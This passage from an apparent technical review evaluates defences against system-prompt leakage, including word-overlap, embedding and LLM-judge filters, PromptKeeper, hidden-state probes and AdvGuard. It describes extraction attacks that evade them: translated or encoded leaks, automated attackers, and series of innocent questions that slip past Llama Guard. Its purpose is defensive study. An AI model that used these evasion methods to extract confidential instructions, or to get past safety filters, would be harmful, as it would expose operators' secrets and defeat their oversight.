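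The exact size of the drop is less certain. In a test on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, one set of answers had an average ROUGE-L of 0.99 but an average cosine similarity of 0.40. Near-perfect copies can't differ that much in meaning, so the embedding software probably failed on some of them and recorded zeros. The same fault could have lowered the scores for translations, though those scores are fairly even across the 12 styles.

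The English rewordings are a weak test of embeddings because they kept much of the original wording. Their average ROUGE-L was above 0.5 in every style, so a word-overlap filter would also have caught many of them. DeepSeek's answers to plain requests are a better test. None was an exact copy, and their average ROUGE-L was 0.28, but their average cosine similarity was 0.81 and the judge's average ratio was 0.69. The embeddings therefore picked up a leak that word overlap would mostly miss. But 0.81 is only slightly above the 0.77 average for some of GPT-5's guarded answers, so it would be hard to set a threshold between them.

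These disagreements don't appear in every test. *SEPS* (2025) compared ROUGE, cosine similarity and an LLM judge in research on *unlearning*, training a model to forget chosen material. The correlations between the three were all above 0.95, which the paper takes as support for the judge. But measures can agree closely when most answers either keep both the wording and the meaning or lose both. Translation changes the wording but keeps the meaning, so a high correlation on other kinds of answers is little help in choosing a measure for translated leaks.

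An embedding threshold can also cause researchers to miss leaks. Das and colleagues took their cut-off for a successful attack, a cosine similarity of 0.9, from an earlier study in which most extracted prompts scored above it. If the skill-file results are typical, a complete Chinese translation would count as a failed attack.

Translating the secret in advance would reduce the language problem, because the filter could then compare a Chinese answer with a Chinese version of the secret. Multilingual embeddings might make this unnecessary, but the skill-file study tested only one embedding model. Neither approach would help with an encoded answer unless the software decoded it first.

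### Combining a judge with a word check

Wang and colleagues propose a filter called LAN ("LLM and NVRecall"). It flags an answer if the LLM judge's leakage ratio is at least 0.60 or if a word-based score called NVRecall is at least 0.80. Flagging on either condition should catch more leaks than one check alone, but it also produces the false alarms of both.

NVRecall is a looser version of the near-verbatim recall that Ahmed and colleagues used to measure copied books. It keeps the same minimum lengths, 20 words and then 100, but joins matches across gaps of up to four words and then 40, instead of two and then ten. It splits the texts into words at spaces.

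On *find-skills*, a score of 0.80 requires about 670 matching words. NVRecall can therefore catch a nearly complete copy that the judge misses, but it can't detect translations. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so only commands, names and links would match. NVRecall would also score an exact copy of the 12-word refund rule as zero, because a match must be at least 100 words long.

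Like other whole-text scores, the judge's ratio can be low when an answer leaks only part of the prompt. An accurate judge would give about 0.02 to an answer that revealed only the refund rule from a 600-word system prompt. Even an exact copy of half the prompt could stay below both thresholds. LAN suits a skill file whose value lies in the complete workflow, but an operator with one very sensitive rule would need to check for leaks of that rule separately.

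In the main test, which excluded the translation and rewording requests, LAN blocked every exact copy. With plain requests, it reduced average ROUGE-L from 0.80 to 0.02 and the average leakage ratio from 0.91 to 0.05. These averages don't show what share of leaks it caught. Average cosine similarity fell to 0.14, far below the scores of even the guarded answers in the table, so a model probably counts as zero in the average when the filter blocked all its answers.

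LAN did worst on queries that combined a hypothetical scenario with step-by-step questions. Filtering lowered the average ratio for these queries from 0.81 to 0.39. By the judge's estimate, the answers that got through still revealed a substantial part of the file.

The leakage ratio falls partly because of how the test is designed. GPT-5.4 produces both the ratio used to measure leaks and the ratio used to block them, so removing every answer rated 0.60 or higher must lower the average. If the judge mistakenly gave a leak a ratio of 0.1, the answer would pass the filter and then count as evidence that little had leaked. The lower ROUGE-L scores are better evidence because they don't depend on the judge, but they can't confirm that the filter works on translations. Confirming that would require people to label a sample of the answers.

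### What no false alarms in 120 means

To check for false alarms, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write 120 harmless requests related to *find-skills* and ran LAN on the agent's answers. LAN flagged none of them.

Seeing no false alarms in 120 answers is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any false positive rate up to about 2.5%. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in 120 independent answers is (1 − f)¹²⁰, which falls to 5% when f is about 2.5%. A service that sends 10,000 harmless answers a day could therefore have up to about 250 false alarms a day.

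The calculation also assumes that the 120 requests resemble those of real users. They all concern one skill, whose job is to give people some of the commands in its own file, so they are a more demanding test than unrelated questions would be. But a skill that drafts contracts from a confidential template might reproduce much more of its file in a normal answer, and this test doesn't measure how often LAN would block such answers.

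### A table that contradicts the filter's rule

The paper also gives results for LAN, a cosine filter and an exact-match filter on the translated and reworded answers. Read as the leakage that remains after filtering, these results make little sense:

- LAN leaves the scores unchanged in 23 of the 24 combinations of query style and rewording. These include answers with an average leakage ratio of 0.96, although its rule flags anything at or above 0.60.
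- The exact-match filter removes nearly all the Chinese translations, which it has no way to recognise. In the two cases where one answer in ten was an exact copy, it leaves the copy in place.
- The cosine filter leaves the reworded answers untouched in the four styles where their average similarity to the file is above 0.95, and removes nearly everything in the eight styles where it is lower.

All three patterns are the opposite of what the filters should produce. They make much more sense if the columns show what each filter caught. LAN would then have caught nearly everything, the cosine filter would have caught mainly the closest rewordings and no translations, and the exact-match filter would have caught only exact copies. One entry still doesn't fit, because the cosine filter would have missed an exact copy among the translations.

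Wang and colleagues interpret the table the opposite way, concluding that LAN's thresholds are too permissive for heavily transformed leaks. The paper's second version does not resolve this contradiction, so the table is no basis for ranking the three filters.

The unfiltered scores give some idea of how many answers LAN's rule should flag. In every style, the translated answers had an average leakage ratio of at least 0.91. No ratio can be higher than 1, so if a share p of the answers scored below 0.60, the average could be at most 0.6p + (1 − p). For that to reach 0.91, p can't be more than 22.5%, so the rule should flag at least 77% of the translations in each style. For the rewordings, whose lowest average was 0.85, it should flag at least 62%. These figures assume the judge gives much the same ratio each time it reads an answer.

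### How often judges agree with people

Several recent studies have compared LLM judges with human labels on other kinds of leaks. These studies often report *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

*MuPPET* (2026), a benchmark for assistants in group conversations, checked its judge on 103 answers from three models. In 94% to 96% of cases, the judge and a human agreed on whether private information had leaked, with kappas between 0.87 and 0.92. Dong and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels about as often on system prompts.

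*PersistBench* (2026) had much less success with a harder question. It tests whether a chatbot with long-term memory brings up facts about a user in conversations where they don't belong. On 52 labelled answers, the judge had 85% recall and 68% precision, which implies that it found 17 of 20 leaks and flagged eight of 32 harmless answers. The paper describes this as a slight tendency to over-flag that is preferable for safety. That may be true for a benchmark, but an output filter that blocked a quarter of harmless answers would be unusable.

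Judges can also miss leaks, especially partial ones. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), which tests unlearning in 174 languages, splits protected information into individual facts. Its judge, Qwen3.5-27B, marks each fact as undisclosed, partly disclosed or fully disclosed. On 192 facts that a person also labelled, the judge's rate of full disclosure was 4.1 percentage points lower than the person's, a difference that could be due to chance. Including partial disclosures widened the gap to 11.4 points (95% interval 6.2 to 17.9).

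Scoring each fact separately is still a good idea for operators. The refund rule has three main facts: the limit is 50 dollars, larger refunds need approval, and the approval must come from a manager. The summary "Refunds over 50 dollars need approval" reveals the first two. A judge with this checklist could flag the summary however long the system prompt was, whereas a single ratio for the whole of a long prompt would be close to zero.

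### Why a good test result may not carry over

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, studied what happens when one agent summarises a conversation for another. The summary may keep a private fact, such as a therapy appointment, but lose the instruction not to share it. The researchers built a judge to detect when the second agent revealed such facts, even if it paraphrased them or named only the general category. They set the judge's threshold on one group of human-labelled answers, then tested it on cases where the summary carried only a vague warning such as "use discretion". Its recall was 97.8% on GPT-5-mini's answers and 94.9% on DeepSeek-R1-32B's, with precision above 97% on both.

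The precision is less impressive than it looks because most of the answers leaked. With the vague warning, 44 of GPT-5-mini's 48 answers leaked, as did 38 of DeepSeek's 48. A judge that flagged every answer would have had a precision of 92% on GPT-5-mini and 79% on DeepSeek. With so few harmless answers, the test provides very little evidence about the false positive rate.

The judge did worse in the next experiment. The researchers deleted listed phrases and their known variants from the summaries, which reduced exact leaks to zero in 288 answers from each model. The judge still flagged 31 of GPT-5-mini's answers and 39 of DeepSeek's. Some of these were reworded leaks, but the researchers found that the judge had also wrongly flagged general language about sensitive subjects. They treated human checks as more reliable.

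The human checks also left considerable doubt. Two outside annotators read 130 of these answers and both found a leak in ten (7.7%). They disagreed on another 27, and their kappa was only 0.39. If every disputed answer were a leak, the rate would be 28%. Some of the judge's apparent errors may therefore be cases where people disagree about what counts as a leak, and changing the threshold can't resolve those.

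Changing the judge can also make a threshold unreliable. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) had three models score the quality of 145 skill files and found that the absolute scores depended on the model doing the scoring. The study measured quality rather than leakage, but its finding is a reason to doubt that LAN's 0.60 cut-off would mean the same thing with a judge other than GPT-5.4. An operator who replaces or updates the judge should retest the threshold on labelled answers, including harmless ones.

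### What the judge has to read

A judge that sees only the answer has to guess whether it contains anything confidential. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested judges with and without the sources on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims paired with source documents. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing scores 0.5. The best judge without the sources scored 0.587, while the worst judge with them scored 0.775. The task was to find unsupported claims rather than leaks, but a leak judge that can't see the confidential instructions has much the same problem. For example, it could easily mistake "Refunds over 50 dollars need approval" for ordinary customer information.

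The judge should see the user's messages as well as the bot's output, because the output alone doesn't show where its content came from (Feng and Stiller, 2026, *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*). If a user pastes in a refund policy and asks the bot to shorten it, the answer may match the bot's confidential rule without revealing anything the user didn't already have.

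Giving the judge this material also creates risks. The user influences the text the judge reads, so that text could contain instructions meant to change the verdict. LAN's judge prompt puts markers around the answer, which may help the judge treat it as data but can't guarantee it. The word check gives some protection because instructions can't change a count of matching words, but it catches only long, nearly exact copies. The judge also returns a short written reason with each ratio, and the operator should keep that reason from the user because it might describe the secret.

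The other drawback is the added computation and delay. Every answer needs an additional model call, and the judge has to process the secret each time. To check a 200-word answer against *find-skills*, it processes more than 1,000 words while the user waits. This may be acceptable for a system prompt or a skill file, particularly if the provider can reuse its processing of the unchanging part of the judge's prompt. Supplied documents are often far longer, so an operator would have to limit the judge to the passages the system retrieved for the answer.

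Running an overlap filter first would avoid few calls to the judge. It can block obvious copies, but most answers in ordinary use are harmless and would still go to the judge. Using an embedding filter to choose which answers the judge reads would avoid more calls, but unless the filter compared texts in the same language, it could discard the translations that the judge is best placed to catch.

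## Can a leak be detected without comparing texts?

Overlap filters, embedding filters and LLM judges all compare an answer with the secret. A detector can instead examine how predictable the answer was, the model's internal state before it answered, or what the user asked. These methods don't depend on shared wording, so a translation or paraphrase doesn't automatically evade them.

Their designers were mostly thinking of deliberate extraction, but an innocent question can also cause a leak. Suppose a customer asks the shop's bot, "Can I get my money back on a 70-dollar order?" It replies, "Yes, but refunds above 50 dollars need approval from a manager." The answer reveals the confidential refund rule, even though the customer wasn't trying to learn it.

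### How predictable was the answer?

Before a language model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, use these probabilities to detect leaks. They calculate an answer's *mean log-likelihood*, M, which for an answer of n tokens is:

M = (1/n) × the sum of log P(token | system prompt, question, earlier tokens)

A model that is copying or translating text from its context has few sensible choices for the next token, so a leak should usually have a higher M than an ordinary answer. PromptKeeper turns this into a test:

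1. Before launch, the operator collects answers that can't leak the system prompt by running the model without it on a general question. Software calculates M for each answer and fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the results.
2. The operator runs the model with the system prompt, using a request meant to make it reveal the prompt in several languages, and fits a second curve to those answers.
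3. In use, the software calculates M for each new answer. The model has already produced the probabilities while writing, so this step needs no extra call.
4. The software divides the height of the leak curve at M by the height of the no-leak curve. The result is the *likelihood ratio*, and a high value suggests a leak.
5. The answer passes only if the ratio is below a cut-off. The operator sets the cut-off by choosing α (alpha), the share of leaks they will tolerate missing.

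Suppose, with invented numbers, that M averages −0.5 for leaks and −1.5 for answers written without the prompt, and that both curves have a standard deviation of 0.25. If α is 0.05, the cut-off is −0.91, because 5% of leaks have an M below that. Of the no-leak answers, 0.9% are above the cut-off. Lowering α to 0.01 moves the cut-off to −1.08 and raises that share to 4.7%.

The paper's vocabulary is easy to misread. A hypothesis test starts from a *null hypothesis*, an assumption that it keeps unless the data count strongly against it, and PromptKeeper's null hypothesis is that the answer leaks. A "false positive" is therefore an answer that the test wrongly clears, or in ordinary terms a missed leak. An α of 0.05 means a target recall of 95%, not a false positive rate of 5%. (A footnote in the paper adds to the confusion by defining a "true positive" as a correctly detected leak, which doesn't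 fit this null hypothesis.)

The 95% target also depends on real leaks resembling the ones in step 2. Read literally, the published request for that step is for translations of a short instruction, not the system prompt, so some of the answers used for the leak curve may not have been leaks.

M is an average, so it can miss a short leak in a long answer. If 15 tokens of a 200-token answer reveal the refund rule and the rest is ordinary text, M in the invented example would be about −1.43, and the answer would pass easily. The customer's one-sentence answer is more likely to fail because almost all of it restates the rule.

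### When a refusal confirms a guess

Most filters respond to a leak by refusing or returning nothing. Jiang and colleagues point out that this can reveal the secret to someone who has a guess. If the shop's bot will repeat a sentence about a 30-dollar refund limit but returns nothing when the amount is changed to 50 dollars, its silence confirms that the limit is 50 dollars. Security researchers call such indirect evidence a *side channel*. Overlap filters and LLM judges can create one too, because whether they block an answer depends on the secret's content.

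The researchers demonstrated the problem with an email-writing bot whose system prompt set a limit of 100 words. They asked it to repeat sentences that stated the limit with different numbers, and had PromptKeeper return an empty answer whenever it detected a leak. The bot repeated numbers far from 100 and returned nothing for numbers close to it, whatever value of α they chose.

PromptKeeper solves this by writing a new answer instead of refusing. It reruns the question with a *dummy prompt*, which has the same length and language as the real one but contains only general instructions. The model can't reveal a rule that is not in its context. With this change, the email bot repeated every number, including those near 100, so its behaviour no longer revealed the limit.

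That test used one system prompt and a request that any model could satisfy without being given the limit. Other questions are harder to answer from a dummy prompt. The reply to the customer with the 70-dollar order would come from a model that had no information about the shop's refunds, and it might promise the money back. If the bot normally has a name or an unusual style, the user could also infer from a sudden change to generic prose that a filter had intervened.

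PromptKeeper can check an answer as it appears to the user and switch to the dummy prompt partway through. This avoids a delay, but the user keeps any text shown before the switch.

### PromptKeeper's own results

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with 79 system prompts from real custom GPTs. They tried 16 extraction queries, six of which asked for a translation. They also asked each bot everyday questions about what it does, collected 64 short answers, and had a separate model reconstruct the prompt from them. The table shows the word overlap between the recovered text and the real prompt as an F1 score from 0 to 100. The researchers translated foreign-language answers into English before scoring them.

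| Protection | Llama, extraction queries | Llama, everyday questions | Mistral, extraction queries | Mistral, everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 33.6 | 59.2 | 37.2 |
| Rewriting suspicious questions | 48.8 | 31.9 | 52.4 | 33.5 |
| Instruction not to disclose | 55.6 | 31.5 | 56.6 | 34.3 |
| Embedding check, then a new answer | 25.7 | 31.2 | 30.9 | 33.8 |
| PromptKeeper | 13.2 | 24.5 | 16.7 | 27.8 |
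| No system prompt at all | 12.6 | 22.0 | 16.2 | 21.5 |

The last row is the right baseline, because even a model with no system prompt produces some of the same words by chance. PromptKeeper removed about 99% of the excess over that baseline on both models under extraction queries. The embedding check did worse, partly because its embedding model is mainly English and missed translated prompts.

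When attacks used everyday questions, PromptKeeper removed 78% of the excess on Llama and 60% on Mistral, while the other protections hardly helped. But some of the excess remained, so a bot can pass the test while describing itself in ways that help someone reconstruct its prompt.

These scores measure what an attacker recovered, not how many harmless answers the test flagged. To check whether the bots remained useful, the researchers had GPT-4 rate how well answers followed the system prompt. By that measure, PromptKeeper balanced protection and usefulness better than the alternatives, and raising α made the answers more faithful to the prompt but slightly increased leakage.

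An operator also needs the probability of every token, which many commercial services don't provide. The curves are specific to one system prompt, so a bot that adds different documents to its context for each question would need new curves each time, unless the operator could prepare them for a small number of templates.

### Why ordinary answers fail the test

An independent comparison was much less favourable. Yang and colleagues, whose survey found leaks in most public applications, released a benchmark called LeakBench in June 2026. It has 50 system prompts, 200 extraction queries for each of three models, and about 5,000 ordinary questions that suit the prompts. GPT-4.1 scored how much of the prompt each answer revealed and how useful the ordinary answers were, both from 1 to 10. Each cell in the table gives leakage (lower is better), then usefulness (higher is better).

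| Defence | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to disclose | 4.73 / 7.29 | 6.14 / 7.64 | 5.76 / 6.64 |
| Rare words inserted around the prompt | 5.37 / 7.24 | 6.02 / 7.13 | 5.40 / 6.00 |
| Long meaningless prefix | 5.66 / 7.40 | 5.63 / 7.42 | 5.67 / 6.26 |
| Decoy instruction | 5.51 / 7.11 | 6.20 / 7.21 | 5.25 / 6.30 |
| Limit on how much to quote | 6.08 / 7.63 | 7.09 / 7.59 | 6.39 / 7.09 |
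| PromptKeeper | 2.58 / 3.99 | 5.85 / 5.57 | 2.53 / 4.45 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.14 / 4.34 | 1.12 / 5.34 | – |
| SysVec | 1.08 / 3.98 | 1.11 / 4.36 | 1.95 / 4.13 |
| AREA | 1.57 / 6.53 | 1.40 / 7.13 | 2.06 / 6.27 |

The first five defences only add text to the system prompt. They keep the bot useful but let a lot leak. On Llama 2 and Mistral, PromptKeeper leaked roughly half as much as these defences, but its usefulness score was about 4, compared with 6 to 8 for the others. On Llama 3.1, it leaked as much as they did and was still less useful.

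Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of usefulness to the variety of ordinary answers. PromptKeeper relies on M falling in a narrow range when nothing has leaked, but M varies much more across answers to open-ended questions. In the invented example, doubling the standard deviation of M for harmless answers from 0.25 to 0.5 would raise the share of them above the cut-off from 0.9% to 12%. Each false alarm replaces a good answer with one generated without the instructions, which is bound to score badly.

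This explanation is convincing, although the researchers don't report the false positive rate that would confirm it. Jiang and colleagues' definition of leakage gives a more fundamental reason to expect false alarms. It covers any statistical dependence between the answer and the system prompt, and every answer from a bot that follows its instructions depends on them. They acknowledge that zero dependence is impractical and use it only as a reference point. But their no-leak curve comes from a model without the prompt, so it doesn't show how the bot's own harmless answers would score.

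The failure on Llama 3.1 is harder to explain, because PromptKeeper had almost eliminated leakage on that model in its designers' tests. LeakBench includes newer extraction queries and some found by automatic search, and perhaps more of the responses to these fell on the wrong side of the cut-off. Both sets of tests used small models, and the three in LeakBench date from 2023 and 2024, so neither result is much evidence of how the method would work on a current commercial model.

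The last three defences in the table aim to prevent leaks, not detect them. PromptObfuscation and SysVec replace the written system prompt with numbers that have a similar effect on the model, so there is no text to copy. AREA, Yang and colleagues' own defence, keeps the text and adds a short trained signal that makes the model pay more attention to an instruction not to disclose it.

AREA has the best balance in the table, but it can still leak paraphrases of the prompt. In one test, an automated attacker ran for 90 rounds, and the researchers selected the queries whose answers came closest to the real prompt. The average embedding similarity rose to about 0.67, and most of what leaked was paraphrase or general restatement. A real attacker couldn't select queries this way without already knowing the prompt.

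### Reading the model's state before it answers

As a model reads its input, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*. Dong and colleagues tested whether the hidden state at the end of the user's message, before the model has written anything, shows that a leak is coming. Their detector is a *linear probe*, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1:

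probability of a leak = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w the weights, b a constant, and σ the function that converts the total. The researchers got good results by joining the hidden states from three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way through the model.

To train a probe, they paired their 212 system prompts with 44 extraction queries and recorded whether the model leaked in any of its sampled answers. They held out about a fifth of the prompts and a fifth of the queries for testing. The table gives the AUROC (called AUC in the SIGIL simulations) for distinguishing cases that leaked from those that didn't.

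| Model | Familiar prompts and queries | New prompts | New queries | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.938 | 0.905 | 0.935 | 0.936 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.958 | 0.950 | 0.932 | 0.928 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.908 | 0.902 | 0.907 | 0.904 |

Probes with random weights scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, so arbitrary weights do not pick up the signal. A more complex classifier did little better than the linear one, and on Qwen-2.5-7B as few as 128 labelled cases were enough to train a fairly accurate probe.

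The probe runs before the model writes an answer, so the answer's wording can't affect it. A model that is about to reveal its prompt in English may be in a similar internal state to one that is about to reveal it in Chinese, even though the two answers would share almost no words. The operator can also stop a risky request before the user sees anything, which saves the compute needed to generate the answer.

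In the test with translated and encoded leaks, the probe caught 89.1% of them, fewer than the LLM judge (99.5%) but far more than ROUGE-L. Its precision was 91.0%, and the judge's was 75.4%. That works out to about 90 false alarms in the 3,850 harmless cases (2.3%) for the probe and about 330 (8.7%) for the judge. The comparison may favor the probe, because the seven extraction queries came from the same 44 that the researchers had used for training, and only eight of those were held out.

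The probe's average AUROC dropped to 0.845 on an unfamiliar kind of attack, software-optimised extraction queries, which often look like gibberish. Adding an instruction not to leak the prompt made less difference, and the probe still scored 0.897 without retraining. The instruction also barely reduced leaking on Qwen-2.5-7B, where the share of individual answers that leaked fell from 28.8% to 26.4%.

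A probe can also help an operator compare versions of a system prompt before launch. Dong and colleagues wrote ten versions of each of five system prompts and found that the probe's scores closely matched how often each version leaked (a rank correlation of 0.849). One prompt, for a bot that gives home remedies as a wise old woman, leaked 228 times in its safest version and 462 times in its riskiest, although all the versions asked for the same thing.

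Probes need access to the model's internals, so an operator who rents a model can't use one unless the provider builds it. Each model also needs its own probe and labelled examples, and mistakes in the labels carry over to the probe. The researchers labelled most answers automatically, using the method that missed the full paraphrase of the do-it-yourself prompt, so the probes' scores partly measure agreement with flawed labels.

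It is unclear how a probe would classify the customer's question about the 70-dollar order. All 9,328 cases in the main experiment were extraction attempts, and ordinary questions appeared only later, as examples of harmless traffic. The probe was trained to detect when a model is about to comply with an extraction attempt, and a bot that mentions a confidential rule while doing its normal job may be in a different state.

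### Screening the questions

An operator who can't see inside the model can still check what users ask. Some companies already screen for *prompt injection*, text that tries to make a model abandon its task and follow someone else's instructions, but this doesn't work well for leaks. Yang and colleagues found that DataSentinel, a leading injection detector, caught 38.3% of the extraction queries in LeakBench. A polite request to read back earlier text contains no order to abandon the task, so such a detector is unlikely to flag it.

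PromptKeeper's results show that rewriting suspicious questions is not much better. In one case, the rewrite removed an order to ignore the instructions but kept the part of the request that made the model repeat them.

AdvGuard, which Nayan and colleagues presented in October 2026, is designed specifically for extraction. It sees only the user's questions and has three stages:

1. A small language model trained on extraction attempts scores each question, and AdvGuard blocks any that score above 0.8.
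2. For the remaining questions, the software calculates embeddings and links each new question to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough. Someone who keeps rephrasing the same request creates a growing cluster. A statistical test picks out clusters that are unusually large or closely linked.
3. A neural network examines the pattern of links in those clusters, to separate extraction from harmless repetition such as several rounds of editing the same letter. If it decides that a cluster is an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

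In tests where one query in ten was an extraction attempt, AdvGuard caught between 91.1% and 100% of the attempts, with a false positive rate of at most 3.4%. Two general-purpose screening tools, PromptGuard and LLM Guard, did worst on queries from LeakAgent, an automated attacker. PromptGuard caught about 35% of these and LLM Guard about 71%, while AdvGuard caught at least 94%.

Much of this success depends on seeing many attempts. When the researchers tested AdvGuard on long conversations and judged each question separately, recall was only 69%, and the false positive rate ranged from 1.9% to 18.3%. The first stage alone caught at least 95% in another test with different collections of questions, so recall depends heavily on the kind of attempt. The later stages don't start until a cluster has 30 questions, so a user who gets the prompt on the third try will have faced only the first stage.

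Nayan and colleagues also measured what two automated attackers recovered from four small models. Without a defence, the average ROUGE-L score was between 0.91 and 0.98. PromptKeeper lowered it to between 0.12 and 0.37, and AdvGuard to between 0.12 and 0.52. The 0.52 average was for LeakAgent against Qwen 2.5, where only 1% of the recovered prompts were exact copies. That overlap is too high to dismiss as chance, so many of the other recovered prompts were probably partial or lightly reworded leaks.

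The evaluation used only English questions, although extraction attempts often use other languages. The researchers also acknowledge that AdvGuard may miss very short sessions, heavily disguised questions, and attempts spread over several accounts.

AdvGuard avoids the side channel that PromptKeeper's designers found. It never receives the system prompt, so its refusals can't depend on the prompt's contents, and a blocked question doesn't confirm a guess about them. A probe can't guarantee this, because the hidden state it reads depends partly on the system prompt.

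However, AdvGuard doesn't check the bot's answers, so it can't detect what they reveal. It would probably allow the customer's question about the 70-dollar order, since nothing in the question suggests extraction, and it would miss the refund rule disclosed in the answer. It would also block an extraction attempt that the model would have refused anyway.

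## Which leaks escape a check of single answers, and what do false alarms cost?

Suppose the shop's bot tells one customer that a 45-dollar refund is on its way, another that a 60-dollar refund needs approval, and a third that managers handle approvals every morning. All three answers are correct and none states the refund rule, but anyone who reads all three can work out that a manager has to approve refunds above a limit between 45 and 60 dollars.

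Checking one answer at a time gives no good reason to block any of these. The same is true when someone infers a prompt's content from a bot's normal behavior. Strictly speaking, this inference is not a leak, because no answer discloses the protected text, but it may reveal much the same content.

### Secrets that come out in pieces

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure what a person learns from a whole series of answers. If p is the person's confidence in the correct conclusion before the series and q is their confidence afterwards, then:

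leakage = q × log(q / p)

For example, a customer might go from 10% to 90% sure that the refund limit is 50 dollars. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but its leakage is only 0.02, because the customer still has almost no idea what the limit is.

The researchers tested this on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that a safety filter called Llama Guard 3 had flagged. A small model asked a larger model behind the filter a series of innocent-looking questions, then used the answers to choose an option. With Mistral 7B asking the questions, average leakage on the biology set was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for an established method that tries to get the forbidden answer directly. An attempt typically took six exchanges and raised an average of 0.34 flags, compared with 1.15 for the direct method. Leakage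 was also higher with the series of questions in the other three comparisons, though one of those differences could easily be due to chance.

Llama Guard checks for dangerous subjects and has no copy of the correct answers. A leak detector has the secret, but this helps only if at least one answer contains enough of it to match.

An attack that combines several answers may still reveal confidential text in each one. In *PLEAK*, Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) exactly reconstructed the system prompts of 68% of 50 applications on Poe by keeping the text that several answers had in common. Each answer must therefore have contained much of the prompt, giving a filter something to find.

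Checking all the answers in a conversation together would catch a secret that comes out in pieces within that conversation, but not one spread over several conversations or accounts. It would also cause more false alarms, since a long, ordinary exchange about refunds will eventually reveal most of the refund policy.

A guarantee against gradual leakage requires a very strict limit on each answer. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each answer can leak at most ε (epsilon), k answers can leak at most kε, plus an extra amount if the answers depend on one another. Ignoring the extra amount, an operator who wants to keep total leakage across 100 answers to at most 1 has to limit each answer to 0.01.

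The researchers describe a way to do this. The bot gives its real answer with a probability of ε divided by the worst possible leakage from one answer, and otherwise returns an empty response. If the most revealing answer could leak 0.5, the bot would answer only 2% of questions. It would have to withhold this many answers to guarantee protection in the worst case, although most real conversations would leak far less. Limiting the number of questions per user is a cruder protection, but it reduces k without degrading the answers.

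### Prompts inferred from ordinary answers

In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) trained a model, *output2prompt*, to infer a system prompt from 64 short answers to ordinary requests, such as asking a bot what it can help with. The table shows how close the inferred prompts were to the originals, with similarity and overlap scores out of 100. The last column shows GPT-4o's judgment of whether the two prompts would probably produce similar outputs.

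| Original prompts | Cosine similarity | BLEU | Word overlap (F1) | Judged similar in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 98.1 | 36.8 | 73.8 | 99.0% |
| Real custom GPTs | 89.9 | 6.4 | 37.6 | 65.5% |
| Role-playing prompts | 83.9 | 2.1 | 28.8 | 77.2% |

The first row is the least informative. GPT-3.5 wrote those prompts from the names and public descriptions of real custom GPTs. Much of what output2prompt recovered was therefore never secret, and output2prompt had also trained on 25,000 prompts written the same way.

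The real custom GPTs are a better test, though there were only 29. The inferred prompts shared very few word sequences with the originals (BLEU 6.4). Their cosine similarity was 89.9, but this measure changes little when details are missing. In another test, the original prompts averaged 433 tokens and the inferred ones only 204. Cosine similarity was 97.4, almost the same as for prompts half as long, while BLEU was 14.0, compared with 36.7 for the shorter prompts. A high cosine similarity therefore shows that the inferred prompt describes the same sort of bot, but not that it contains the same rules.

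The judge's verdicts are also unreliable. Extra training on 50 role-playing prompts raised output2prompt's cosine similarity on that collection from 83.9 to 92.0, but the share that the judge rated similar in effect fell from 77.2% to 54.5%. The researchers attribute the drop to the judge, which they say often rejects very similar prompts.

Jiang and colleagues used output2prompt with everyday questions to test PromptKeeper. More than half of the word overlap remained when the bots had no system prompt. A similar share of the 37.6 score for real custom GPTs probably comes from wording that output2prompt would have produced anyway.

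Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov acknowledge that output2prompt may fail to recover examples in a prompt, or instructions that apply only in special circumstances. If a bot acts as a historian until a user types a certain keyword, and then acts as a technology forecaster, output2prompt will recover only the historian role. For the shop's bot, it would probably recover the job of helping customers with orders and refunds, but it would not recover the 50-dollar limit unless some of the answers depended on that limit.

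The researchers conclude that filters can't stop this method, because it uses questions that normal users ask. Their argument is convincing for a bot's role and general behaviour, since a filter that hid those would stop the bot from explaining what it does. The evidence is much weaker for specific rules, figures and examples, which are often what an operator most wants to protect.

### Why a filter for meaning can't be complete

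There is also a theoretical argument that no filter can catch every leak, even in a single answer. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, studied filters that block texts because of what they mean. Their main proof has four premises:

1. If a text is forbidden, so is any reversible disguise of it, such as a cipher, provided the reader can undo the disguise.
2. The model can apply any disguise that a user describes.
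3. The filter sees only the answer, and doesn't know which disguises the user can undo.
4. At least one text is allowed and at least one is forbidden.

Some reversible code turns the refund rule into the harmless offer "I can offer you a refund of 20 dollars on this order today." The model could have used that code (second premise), and the filter can't rule out that it did (third premise), so the filter must block the offer (first premise). The same reasoning applies to every allowed text, which contradicts the fourth premise, so the filter must either block everything or allow everything.

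The proof is valid, but it assumes the filter must block any answer that could be a disguised secret. Only someone who already knows the refund rule can easily define a code that turns it into this particular offer. A user who doesn't know the rule would need a general method, such as encryption, and the result would usually look like gibberish. A shop's bot doesn't need to produce gibberish, so the operator can block such answers without understanding them.

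The same paper's second argument is based on Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is acceptable. This matters if an answer contains code, since the code could print the refund rule when someone runs it. The researchers accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. It also has little bearing on a bot that only writes sentences about refunds.

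### Which premises hold for an operator

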